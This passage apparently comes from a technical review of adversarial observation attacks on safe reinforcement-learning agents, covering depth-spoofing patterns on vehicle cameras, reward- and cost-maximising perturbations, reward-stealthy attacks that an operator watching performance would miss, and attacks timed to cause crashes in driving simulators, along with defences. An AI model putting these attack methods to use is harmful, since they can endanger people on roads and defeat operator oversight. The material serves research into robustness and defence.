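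In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) controlled the estimated depth of real obstacles using simple repeating patterns that required no machine learning to design. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres nearer than they were. An earlier attack, *DepthVanish*, used optimised textures. Repeating these textures worked poorly on physical patches until regular gaps separated the repeats.

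In the road test, Bhupathiraju and colleagues projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the perception system place part of that vehicle too close, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warned that sudden hard braking could endanger the vehicles behind, and that fences and other regular structures can cause the same errors without an attacker.

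A test in which the car brakes too late would be more relevant to overconfidence. The 20-metre figure shows that the camera error can make an obstacle appear farther away than it is, but that figure is a maximum, and a car would crash only if the error lasted through the moment when it should brake. In the braking example, a car that should brake 16 metres from the obstacle but does so half a second late would be 8.5 metres away when it braked, and would hit the obstacle at about 9.8 metres per second. To cause that delay, the attacker would have to add up to 7.5 metres to the distance reading.

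The study tested the attack on perception systems: two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. None was a reinforcement learning agent, so the study contains no value estimates or action preferences. It shows that an attacker can supply the false distance, but not how a learned policy would respond to it. A policy trained on several sensors might rely on depth less than a fixed braking rule does.

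### Expected cost

The cost value function V_c(s) is the expected discounted sum of future costs. It covers any hazard to which a designer can attach a cost, including those with no obvious distance, such as overheating. It also depends on the agent's behaviour, so a car 16 metres from the obstacle has a high V_c if its policy never brakes, even though m is still positive.

However, V_c combines the probability of harm and its timing in a single number. If a crash is assigned a penalty of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 100 steps has a value of 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of crashing now. A policy that crashes immediately on one drive in ten also satisfies a limit of κ = 0.1, because the limit applies only to the average.

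The V_c values that agents learn tend to be too low. When an agent is over its cost limit, training favours the actions with the lowest estimated cost, so noise biases the estimates downwards. This is the reverse of the reward overestimation described earlier.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost values learned by two standard safe learning methods with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The learned values were consistently and significantly too low during training across several environments. They reduced violations by adding an extra cost to states that resemble unsafe ones the agent has visited. Even without an attack, an agent may therefore underestimate the cost of a dangerous state, so a low V_c under attack is not necessarily caused by the attack.

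### Criticality and counting mistakes

Criticality is how much a wrong action now would worsen the outcome. In Pong it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, but when the ball is close, one wrong move can lose the point. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a measurable quantity, and their longer *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) worked out the method in detail. True criticality at time t is the expected loss of reward when n consecutive random actions replace the agent's own:

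c(t, n) = E[R | π] − E[R | n random actions from t, then π],

where R is the total discounted reward from time t. The result is in units of reward, so in a game it can be read in points. Random actions sometimes include the right one, so n is only roughly a number of mistakes.

To estimate c, the researchers saved the game at time t and replayed it from there at least ten times with different random actions. They continued until the average loss was 95% likely to lie within 0.2 of the true value. This process is far too slow for a running agent, which needs a proxy it can compute immediately from present and past observations. Grushin and colleagues adapted a proxy that other researchers had used to time attacks. It is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values or, for agents that output probabilities, between the highest and lowest log probabilities.

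A lookup table connects the proxy to true criticality. To build it, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes, picked one moment from each, and recorded the proxy together with the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half the moments at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy values, because high values are rare in ordinary play. For each proxy value and number of random actions, they then estimated the loss that true criticality stays below in 95% of cases.

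The safety margin is the largest n for which this loss, and the loss for every smaller n, stays within a tolerance ζ that the user chooses. If the table gives a margin of 4, the expected loss from four random actions will exceed ζ in only about 5% of such situations. On 200 moments reserved for testing, the bound held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and n.

Grushin and colleagues tested whether small margins give warning of failure in Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player's ship shoots at approaching enemies. They trained two agents to an intermediate level with two standard algorithms, A3C and APE-X, and ran 100 episodes. Just before the A3C agent's ship was destroyed, the proxy, whose high values indicate small margins, was in the top 5% of all its values in 47% of cases. For APE-X the figure was 22%. With a tolerance of 1 point of discounted reward, the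 A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole episodes and 2.5 actions one step before the ship was destroyed.

If the proxy were unrelated to losses, only 5% of losses would come with a top-5% warning, so the proxy does help predict them. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a human who supervised only those 5% of decisions could prevent almost half the losses. However, no human intervened in the experiment, and a warning one step before destruction leaves almost no time to react. More than half of the A3C agent's losses, and over three quarters of the APE-X agent's, came without a top-5% warning.

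True criticality can also be low just before the agent is destroyed. It compares random actions with what the agent would have done, and if the agent is already about to fail, random actions can't make the outcome much worse. The proxy often stays high in these cases because the agent learned from similar situations in which its choice did matter, and Grushin and colleagues rely on this to get a useful warning.

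### Margins computed from false observations

The braking example shows how an attacker can inflate such a count. Suppose the car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so at 15 metres per second it travels 1.5 metres per action. When the true distance is 16 metres, its margin is 1.2 metres, which is too small for even one mistake. If the attacker makes the distance appear to be 20 metres, the margin appears to be 5.2 metres, enough for three mistakes.

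A learned proxy has the same weakness, since its only inputs are observations. The lookup table is valid for situations that occur as they did in the 1,000 recorded episodes. An attacker who shows a harmless scene at each dangerous moment makes the proxy low and the estimated margin large. The 95% probability does not apply then, because none of the recorded episodes paired a false scene with a real hazard.

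Smaller perturbations could move the proxy either way. In the two-input car of the earlier sections, the gap between the two log probabilities equals the size of g. It is 0.2 for the true observation, 0.1 under the attack with ε = 0.05, and 1.3 under the attack with ε = 0.25. The weaker attack would therefore make the situation look less critical and the stronger one more critical, although both make the car keep its speed. On a safe road with the lorry 80 metres away, the gap is 1.4. For this car, the proxy mostly reflects a strong preference for keeping speed, so it would be useless as a warning even without an attacker. A designer therefore has to check the proxy against true criticality for each agent, as the Beamrider study did.

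Even true criticality can mislead when the agent is under attack. If the baseline is an agent acting on false observations, that agent may already be going to crash. An agent acting at random would sometimes brake in time, so c could be negative just when the danger is greatest. An experimenter can avoid this by computing criticality from the true state, with the unattacked agent as the baseline, and then comparing it with the margin the attacked agent perceives. Grushin and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they list the effect of attacks on safety margins as future work, including whether designers could make the proxy rise during an attack.

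## Why a falsified observation can draw an agent toward danger

Near a safety limit, the action that earns more reward is often the more dangerous one. A car that earns a point per metre loses points when it brakes for a lorry, and it brakes only because training also taught it to limit safety violations. An attacker can exploit this by choosing false observations that lead the car to earn more reward. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such an attack must cause safety violations. When they tested it on simulated robots, the violations were large, but the proof explains only some of them.

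### Tempting policies

In the constrained problem, a policy is safe if its expected cost V_c(π) is at most κ. The best safe policy, π*, has the highest expected reward of all the safe ones. Liu and colleagues define a tempting policy as any policy with more expected reward than π*:

V_r(π) > V_r(π*).

The argument below has three steps and applies to tasks in which dangerous behaviour can bring more reward, such as driving on a road where a speeding car arrives sooner. Some tasks have no such tempting policies. If the quickest route is also a safe one, an agent that simply maximises reward will be safe without a cost signal.

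1. Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit. If one of them kept to the limit, it would be a safe policy with more reward than the best safe policy, which is a contradiction.
2. An agent under attack behaves like some other policy. If the attacker always shows ν(s) when the true state is s, the agent's actions follow the rule π(a | ν(s)), which maps true states to actions as any policy does.
3. Suppose an attack on π* raises its expected reward above V_r(π*). The rule the agent now follows is then a tempting policy, so its expected cost is above κ.

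The proof doesn't establish how far the cost will exceed κ. The excess could be tiny, so the size of the harm has to be measured experimentally.

A second result is that in a task with tempting policies, the best safe policy, π*, has an expected cost equal to the limit, κ. Suppose the limit is 5, a careful policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 2, and a tempting policy has a reward of 140 and a cost of 12. An agent could choose between them at random before each drive, following the tempting policy 30% of the time. Its expected cost would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5, which is within the limit, and its expected reward would be 112, so the careful policy is not the best safe one. Mixing in a tempting policy in this way improves any policy whose expected cost is below the limit, so V_c(π*) = κ.

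If π* already uses its full cost allowance, any attack that raises its cost will break the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore also propose an attack that raises cost directly. The argument about reward depends only on the first step, not on this second result.

### What the argument assumes

Both results are about averages over many episodes, so an attacked agent whose average cost exceeds κ may still finish many drives without a violation.

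The coin toss also requires a larger class of policies than usual, because the agent has to remember the result for the whole drive, whereas an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. Liu and colleagues remark that most environments don't require this larger class.

The attacker also needs a perturbation budget large enough for some false observation to raise the reward above V_r(π*). Otherwise, the third step does not apply.

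Finally, the theory assumes that the agent follows the best safe policy, which trained agents usually don't. Liu and colleagues trained their agents with a cost limit of 5, but their simulated car had an average cost of only 0.16 without an attack, so the second result doesn't apply to it. The reward argument is also weaker when an agent earns less than π* could, because an attack can then raise its reward without making it tempting, in which case the proof implies nothing about its cost.

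### Three ways to choose a false observation

In the maximum-reward attack, the attacker shows the state ŝ in B(s) that maximises

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q_r(s, a),

where Q_r is the agent's value function for reward. The maximum-cost attack replaces Q_r with Q_c, the same function for cost. Q takes the true state s, as in the gradient attacks described earlier. The attacker finds ŝ by repeated gradient steps, which took less than 10 milliseconds per observation in these experiments. Q assumes that the agent acts on true observations from the next step onward. The attacker therefore chooses each perturbation as if it were the last, although the attack continues throughout the episode.

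An older attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, ignores both reward and cost. In the maximum-action-difference attack, the attacker picks the ŝ that maximises

D_KL( π(· | ŝ) ‖ π(· | s) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained output a bell curve of fixed width over continuous actions such as acceleration. For such agents, the divergence depends only on how far the centre of the curve moves. Accelerating harder and braking harder by the same amount count equally.

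This attack can therefore make an agent safer. On an open road, a car's normal action is to keep its speed, and the largest possible change may be to brake. Braking gives the car a larger safety margin at the next hazard. The attack disrupts the driving and lowers the reward, but it also keeps the car away from states where a wrong action would cause a violation.

Liu and colleagues tried to fix this with a high-risk-only version, which changes the observation only when the true state's cost value V_c(s) is in the top tenth.

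### Attacks on simulated robots

The experiments used three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundaries. Each step outside the boundaries counts as one safety violation, and so does each step above a speed limit. In the Circle task, the robot earns the most reward by moving fast around a circle, but the safe region is a strip narrower than the circle, and each step outside the strip counts as one violation.

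The agents learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a common safe learning method that subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and raises the penalty while the agent is over its cost limit. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points and ran each for 50 episodes per attack. The table gives the average cost per episode, with the average reward in the last column. "Action difference" is the maximum-action-difference attack.

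| Task and ε | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | High-risk-only | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward | Reward: no attack → maximum-reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run, 0.05 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run, 0.025 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run, 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
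| Car-Circle, 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle, 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
| Ant-Circle, 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

Car-Run fits the argument best. Under the maximum-reward attack, cost rose from 0.16 to 184 in episodes of 200 steps, while reward rose from 561 to 625. The reward measures distance covered, and the speed limit caps how far a safe car can travel, so an 11% gain would be hard to achieve without speeding. The cost probably came from steps above the speed limit, starting soon after the car set off. The maximum-cost attack produced nearly identical results, which suggests that the most rewarding behaviour in this task is also the most costly.

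"Danger" here means only that the car was over a limit. Car-Run has nothing for the car to hit, and a step slightly above the speed limit counts the same as a step far above it.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite attack, which minimizes reward, on four of the tasks. In Car-Run it cut reward to 497, and the cost was zero. The cost did not exceed 1.2 in any of the four tasks. For these agents, then, an attack was harmful when it raised reward but only slowed the robot down when it lowered reward.

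The maximum-action-difference attack failed in the same way in Car-Run, where reward dropped to 501 and cost to 0.04. Random noise within the same budget was far more harmful there, with a cost of 16.7, and was also more harmful in Car-Circle. But in Drone-Circle, the maximum-action-difference attack caused the highest cost of all, 42.0. Liu and colleagues call the high-risk-only version more effective than the original, yet it caused a higher cost in only three of the six tasks, and in Ant-Circle the difference was 0.4. However, it alters only about a tenth of the observations.

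The size of the effect also depends on the training method. With the same ε in Car-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised cost to 25 for agents trained with FOCOPS, another safe learning method, and to 14 for agents trained with a third, CVPO. All these agents had a cost near zero without an attack. The figure of 184 applies only to one training method, but the weakness appeared in every method tested.

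### Would anyone notice?

Liu and colleagues call an attack reward-stealthy if it does not lower the agent's reward. They argue that an operator can easily monitor progress towards a goal, whereas a safety signal such as a collision may give no warning until the damage is done. The operator could notice an attack that lowers reward, but one that raises it would look like good performance.

This depends on the operator checking only for bad performance. Liu and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that a car that arrives late looks faulty, but it is hard to say how early is too early. In their Car-Run results, however, unusually good performance seems easy to detect. The standard deviation of the reward without an attack was 1.1, so a reward of 625 was almost 60 standard deviations above normal, and an alarm for unusually high reward would have caught this attack. Such an alarm would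 have been less reliable in Drone-Run and Ant-Run, where the gains of 13 and 11 were smaller than the spread of rewards under attack.

### When reward falls as well

In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused violations even though it lowered the agents' reward, so the argument about tempting policies can't explain this harm.

An exact maximum-reward attack should never lower the expected discounted reward. The attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so in every state the best available ŝ leads to an action with a value at least as high as that of the agent's normal action. The policy improvement theorem then implies that the expected discounted reward can't fall. In Drone-Circle, however, reward fell from 707 to 122, too large a drop for discounting to explain. The learned Q_r was probably inaccurate for the actions the attacker chose, or the gradient search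 found poor solutions. Liu and colleagues believe that the attacks depend heavily on the quality of the learned Q functions.

In these two tasks, the robot may simply have gone off course. A robot that leaves the circle earns little reward, and it also incurs cost if it drifts sideways out of the strip. Random noise alone raised the cost in Car-Circle to 29.6, so the robot can reach danger there without being lured by higher reward.

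The low cost in Drone-Circle may also understate the harm. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that total cost is the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. If an attack makes a drone crash early, the episode ends and cost stops accumulating, so a more damaging attack can have a lower total. Liu and colleagues do not report episode lengths under attack, so we cannot rule this out.

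Fan and colleagues designed an attack that can cause violations without using the victim's reward or cost values. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and trains a separate agent in a similar environment. The attacker then trains a small network to give low scores to observations from the safe recordings and high scores to observations from its own agent, and trains another network on the recordings to predict the next observation. At each step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that would make its own agent choose an action whose predicted next observation scores high, and applies it to the victim's observation.

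The score measures how far a situation departs from what a safe agent normally encounters, and does not measure danger directly. Even so, across five tasks with three budgets each, this attack caused more cost than every other attack with the same access in 12 of 15 cases. In 7 of those 12, it also caused more cost than attacks that used the victim's own value functions. The victims in four of the tasks were trained agents that Liu and colleagues had released. An attack can therefore lead an agent into danger by pushing it away from familiar safe behaviour, as well as by tempting it.

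### How much a single false observation can cost

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the harm from one false observation. If the attacker perturbs only the current step, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

2Lε (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ)).

L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. C_m is the highest possible cost of one step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of moving from s directly into an unsafe state. The factor 2Lε bounds how far the attacker can shift the action probabilities, and the bracket bounds the cost of a bad action, both immediately and in all later steps.

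The bound only weakly supports the conclusion Liu and colleagues draw from the term p_s, that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 if no action can lead directly to an unsafe state (p_s = 0). If some action leads there with certainty (p_s = 1), the bound is 0.1 × 100 = 10.0, about 1% higher.

The second term dominates because it assumes the worst possible future from every state, with a violation at each step forever. An earlier line of the proof is more informative because its bracket contains the expected cost of the next state, V_c(s′), instead of the largest possible value of V_c. If, far from a hazard, no action leads to a next state with a V_c above 0.1, the bound is about 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.01. If, close to the hazard, a bad action brings an immediate cost of 1 and a next state with a V_c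 of 20, the bound is 0.1 × (1 + 19.8) = 2.1. Keeping a distance lowers this version of the bound, so the advice may well be sound even though the published formula barely supports it.

The formula is also loose for neural networks, whose output can change sharply over a short distance. With L = 10, the bound is 99 to 100, but no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 100. A companion bound covers attacks on whole episodes. With L = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, that bound is more than 20,000 above κ, so it does not limit the cost at all.

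### Training under attack and its price

A direct defence is to train the agent under attack. In the adversarial training that Liu and colleagues propose, the agent collects its experience from false observations and learns to maximise reward and respect the cost limit under those conditions. The perturbation budget starts small and grows steadily to ε, because a strong attack at the start could stop the agent from exploring. The method updates the attacker's value functions along with the agent throughout training.

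In principle, an agent that stays within its cost limit under the exact maximum-cost attack will stay within it under every other attack with the same budget, since none can cause more cost. The next table compares standard agents with agents trained under each attack, with cost measured under the maximum-reward attack.

| Task | Reward without attack: standard | Trained on maximum-cost | Trained on maximum-reward | Cost under attack: standard | Trained on maximum-cost | Trained on maximum-reward |
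| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 498 | 184.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 226 | 78.8 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 596 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 275 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 358 | 20.0 | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 123 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Training under attack lowered the cost in every task. It also lowered the reward the agents earned when nobody was attacking, by about 10% in Car-Run, around 40% in Car-Circle and about half in Drone-Circle. An agent that must stay under a speed limit while its observations are wrong has to drive more slowly all the time.

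Car-Run also shows why a rise in reward need not be dangerous. The maximum-reward attack raised the reward of the car trained on maximum-cost attacks from 506 to 549, while its cost stayed at 0.02. The standard car earned 561 with almost no violations, so a reward of 549 is within what a safe agent can achieve, and the attack did not make the car's policy tempting.

The guarantee does not hold in practice, because gradient steps on learned value functions only approximate the worst attack. In Drone-Circle, agents trained on the maximum-reward attack had a cost of 12.3 under the maximum-action-difference attack, compared with 2.4 under the attack they were trained on. Liu and colleagues did not test these agents against attackers trained with reinforcement learning. Earlier research found that, against standard agents, such attackers were much stronger than gradient attacks.

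Liu and colleagues compared adversarial training with a gentler method, state-adversarial regularisation. The agent learns from true observations, but training penalises it for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. This preserved reward well and protected the car in Car-Run fairly well, with a cost of 11.8 under the maximum-reward attack. In Ant-Run it gave no protection, with a cost of 122.7. When the penalty used perturbations from the maximum-reward attack, some agents learned almost nothing, and in Drone-Run the reward was 0.3. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the agent treat high-reward states like the lower-reward states they were made from, so it never learns to exploit the high-reward states.

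Fan and colleagues ranked the defences differently. Against their attack, state-adversarial regularisation reduced the cost, whereas the adversarial training they tested protected agents inconsistently. The two studies used different attacks and agents, so neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new attack.

Later work has tried to make agents robust with less loss of normal performance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed attack strength in training is too destructive in some situations and too weak in others, because errors build up over an episode. Its method varies the strength according to an estimate of how critical each state is, so that the task always stays solvable. With moderate settings, the resulting agents withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their normal performance.

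Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, object that adversarial training for constrained agents has so far treated the perturbation at each step as independent of the last, whereas a real attacker might build up an error gradually. Their method limits how much the perturbation may change between steps, lets that limit grow over time, and trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case cost. In the best case across four tasks, this reduced cost under such attacks by a factor of 191.

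### Several agents with a shared limit

When several agents share a safety limit, the agents an attacker cannot reach may compensate for the ones it has compromised. For example, if one car at a junction fails to yield, another can brake. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) presents an attack that anticipates this compensation.

Their MinMax attack first looks for harmful actions for the compromised agents:

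max over a_M of min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v).

Here a_M is the actions of the compromised agents, a_U is the normal actions of the other agents, and v is a limited adjustment the other agents can make. The attacker thus chooses actions that remain harmful even after the other agents' best response. It then searches for perturbations within ε that make the compromised agents take those actions. One version of the attack uses the value function for cost, and another uses the value function for reward.

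In one test, six agents controlled two simulated robot hands that had to turn objects, and a violation occurred whenever one finger moved beyond a set range. Without an attack, a team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 618.7 at zero cost. The attacker then compromised three randomly chosen agents with ε = 0.06. The cost version of MinMax raised the cost to 21.4, with a reward of 626.6. The ordinary maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 18.6, and the maximum-reward attack raised it to 9.4. Random noise and the maximum-action-difference attack caused no violations. The car in Car-Run responded to the action-difference attack in the same way.

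Most of the harm therefore came from maximizing cost. Anticipating the other agents added only 2.8 over the ordinary maximum-cost attack (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 5.57).

Reward was the better guide for the attacker in another task, where six agents controlled parts of a running robot in a corridor with moving obstacles. The reward version of MinMax caused the highest cost for all four training methods tested. A plausible reason is that running faster brings the robot closer to obstacles, while moving one finger too far does little to help turn an object.

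Zhu and colleagues also extend the one-step cost bound to m compromised agents. The bound grows with m² because the attacker can alter more actions and each altered action can add to the harm. The bound is only an upper limit, and the measured costs grew more slowly. In the hand task, the cost version of MinMax reached 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 with one, two and three compromised agents. Growth proportional to m² would have raised the cost from 8.3 to 33 and then 75. The extended bound also shares the original's weakness of changing very little with the chance of entering an unsafe state.

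A larger perturbation budget did not always raise the cost either. An exact attack could never do worse with a larger budget, because every smaller perturbation would still be available. As in Drone-Circle, the limiting factor seems to be the attacker's search or the learned value functions.

The attack requires access to the agents' policies, their value functions and the full state of the environment. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker without this access could train substitute models from observed behaviour, but leave this for future work.

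### Inferring confidence from these attacks

These experiments recorded the agents' reward, cost and violations. They did not report changes in the agents' confidence, so any rise or fall has to be inferred.

The agents that Liu and colleagues trained draw each action from a bell curve whose width was set during training and doesn't depend on the observation. The entropy of the action probabilities is therefore the same on a safe road, near a hazard and under every attack, so it can't be used to detect a hazard or an attack.

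The value estimate could move in either direction. The maximum-reward attack maximises Q_r(s, a), the value of the action in the true state, and does not use V(ν(s)), the reward the agent expects from the state it perceives. In Car-Run, for example, an attacker might make the car accelerate by showing it a speed below its true one. A slower car is likely to cover less distance, so the agent's expected reward would fall while its actual reward rose. By the working definition above, the agent could still be overconfident, because its signals would match those of a car that is slow enough to accelerate safely. Confirming this would require the value estimates from the attacked episodes.

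Liu and colleagues trained agents with an entropy bonus, which encourages less decisive actions, and tried four sizes of bonus. Even the largest did not stop the maximum-reward attack from drawing agents over the cost limit. In Car-Run, cost under the attack was 159 with the largest bonus and 15 with the smallest, with no steady trend in between. However, they did not record how decisive the agents were at the moment of each violation.

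Zhu and colleagues propose a monitor that would supply part of the missing evidence. It would compare the safety cost an agent predicts with the cost that actually occurs, and raise an alarm when reward looks normal but cost is rising. If false observations led the agent to predict a low cost while violations accumulated, the comparison would show that the agent had underestimated the danger, but only after the first violations had happened.

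## Why a few well-timed perturbations are enough in driving

Most of the attacks on simulated robots in the previous section altered every observation. In driving, many of those alterations would be wasted, because a car on an empty road can brake or accelerate a little without consequence. An attacker who waits for a moment when the car's action matters can alter far fewer observations and is harder to notice. In simulated left turns across traffic, attackers have caused crashes in most episodes by altering two to five of a possible 30 observations.

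### Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

An early timing rule came from Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who attacked agents playing five Atari games. Their attacker computes the agent's preference for its favourite action over its least favoured one,

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

and alters the observation only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. For agents that use Q-values, the attacker first converts these into probabilities. Once the rule triggers, the attacker looks for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose its least favoured action.

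In Pong, for example, a perturbation when the ball was close made the agent move down instead of up and miss, while one when the ball was far away lost it no points. On average across the games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. These results measure only lost points because the games have no separate safety cost.

The rule assumes that a well-trained agent is indifferent between actions when its choice doesn't affect later reward. A strong preference therefore suggests high criticality, which is why the safety margins for Atari agents described earlier use a similar proxy.

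Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents to a chosen state. Their attacker predicted future video frames, planned a sequence of actions that led to the target, and perturbed the observations so that the agent would take each planned action in turn. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. This attack perturbed every observation, but later attacks on driving agents also work by inducing a chosen action.

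### When a strong preference misleads

An agent can strongly prefer one action in every state, even where the choice doesn't matter, because ordinary training doesn't discourage it from always choosing the same one of two equally good actions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) points out that training on reward alone can produce almost deterministic policies, which make every state look critical. The researchers instead used maximum-entropy training, which rewards the agent for acting randomly, so that it commits to an action only where this earns enough reward. Even then, they found that the gap between the best and average Q-values identified critical states more reliably than the policy's entropy. Entropy can be artificially high, for example when a policy exploits the way a simulator clips out-of-range actions.

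An agent can also be undecided at a critical moment. The two-input car from the earlier sections prefers braking by only 0.10 when the lorry is 40 metres away and the gap is closing at 8 metres per second. At 80 metres it prefers keeping speed by 0.60, and at 10 metres it prefers braking by 0.60. With β = 0.5, the rule would trigger at 80 and 10 metres but not at 40. Yet an attack with ε = 0.05 changes the car's action only at 40 metres, because it can shift g by at most 0.3 and g is 1.4 at 10 metres. A wrong action may do more harm when the agent has a strong preference, but it is also harder to induce.

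*CARL* (2025), a method for training agents, by contrast treats high action entropy as the sign of a critical state. The two views need not conflict, because entropy can be high either when an agent's options are equally good or when it has not yet learned which of two very different options is better.

Lin and colleagues' rule has two further problems in driving. It considers only the current step, and it needs a list of discrete actions, whereas many driving agents output a continuous acceleration. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) raises both objections. In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker trains a model to predict the next few states, uses it to test sequences of wrong actions, and attacks only if one of them would do enough damage.

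In TORCS, a driving simulator, the attacker measures damage by how far the car would move relative to the centre of the road. In one example, the attacker finds no sufficiently harmful sequence at step 36 and does not attack. At step 64 it finds one that would take effect by step 67. Altering a single step was enough for the attack to succeed in TORCS, compared with two in Pong. But the attacker needs a hand-written damage measure for each task, and distance from the centre of the road would be a poor one at a junction.

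### Learning when to attack

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand-written measure with a second reinforcement learning agent that learns when to attack. They tested it in the traffic simulator SUMO on an unprotected left turn, in which a car must cross other traffic without traffic lights. The driving agent observes its own speed and direction, and the distance, orientation, speed and direction of up to six nearby vehicles. It then chooses how hard to accelerate or brake, up to 7.6 metres per second squared. Its reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum of 15 metres per second, minus 1 if it crashes. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

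The attacker receives the same observation as the driver, the action the driver is about to take, and the number of attacks left. It outputs a switch, which determines whether to attack, and a lure, which is the target acceleration for the driver. If the switch is on, a gradient method searches within the perturbation budget for a false observation that makes the driving policy output the lure. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues chose this reward over the reverse of the driver's reward because the reverse might teach the attacker only to slow the car down.

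The next table gives collision rates over 100 test episodes for four driving agents. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard training methods, and FNI-RL is designed for safe driving. The perturbations come from the fast gradient sign method.

| Driving agent | No attack | Random lure, every step | Learned lure, every step | Learned lure and timing | Average attacks with learned timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
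| PPO | 10% | 46% | 98% | 96% | 2.5 |
| SAC | 0% | 47% | 94% | 88% | 2.7 |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% | 100% | 94% | 2.0 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% | 100% | 94% | 2.8 |

With a stronger gradient method that takes many small steps, learned timing gave collision rates of 89% to 98% with 2.1 to 3.4 attacks on average. The abstract's claim of a collision rate over 90% within three attacks in most cases slightly overstates the results. Of the eight combinations of agent and gradient method, four meet both conditions and a fifth has a collision rate of exactly 90%. The figure of three attacks is also an average, so some episodes needed more.

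The attacker that altered every observation caused about as many crashes as the one with learned timing, but it used 17 to 23 alterations per episode. The choice of lure affected the collision rate more than timing did, since random lures at every step caused far fewer crashes. With learned timing, the collision rate was also higher in heavier traffic (88% to 98%) than in lighter traffic (64% to 84%).

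*Less is More* describes the attack as black-box, but both gradient methods need gradients, either from the driving policy or from a substitute.

A few perturbed steps can be enough to cause a crash because the change in speed outlasts the attack. Suppose the car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, and an attack makes it accelerate at 7.6 metres per second squared when it would have braked at 7.6. After one step it is travelling 1.5 metres per second faster than it would have been. If nothing corrects this, it will be 3 metres too far forward two seconds later. Three such steps put it about 9 metres too far forward, enough to move it from behind a crossing vehicle into that vehicle's path. Once the attack stops, the agent receives true observations again and may well brake, but by then it can be too late to prevent a crash.

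### Harder conditions for the attacker

Limiting the number of attacks makes the attacker hard to train, because it rarely causes a crash by chance and so rarely earns a reward. To address this, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, collected examples of successful attacks by earlier attackers and trained an ensemble of networks to imitate them. They then trained a new attacker with a penalty for departing from the imitators' behaviour. The penalty shrinks as the new attacker improves, so that mistakes in the examples do not limit it.

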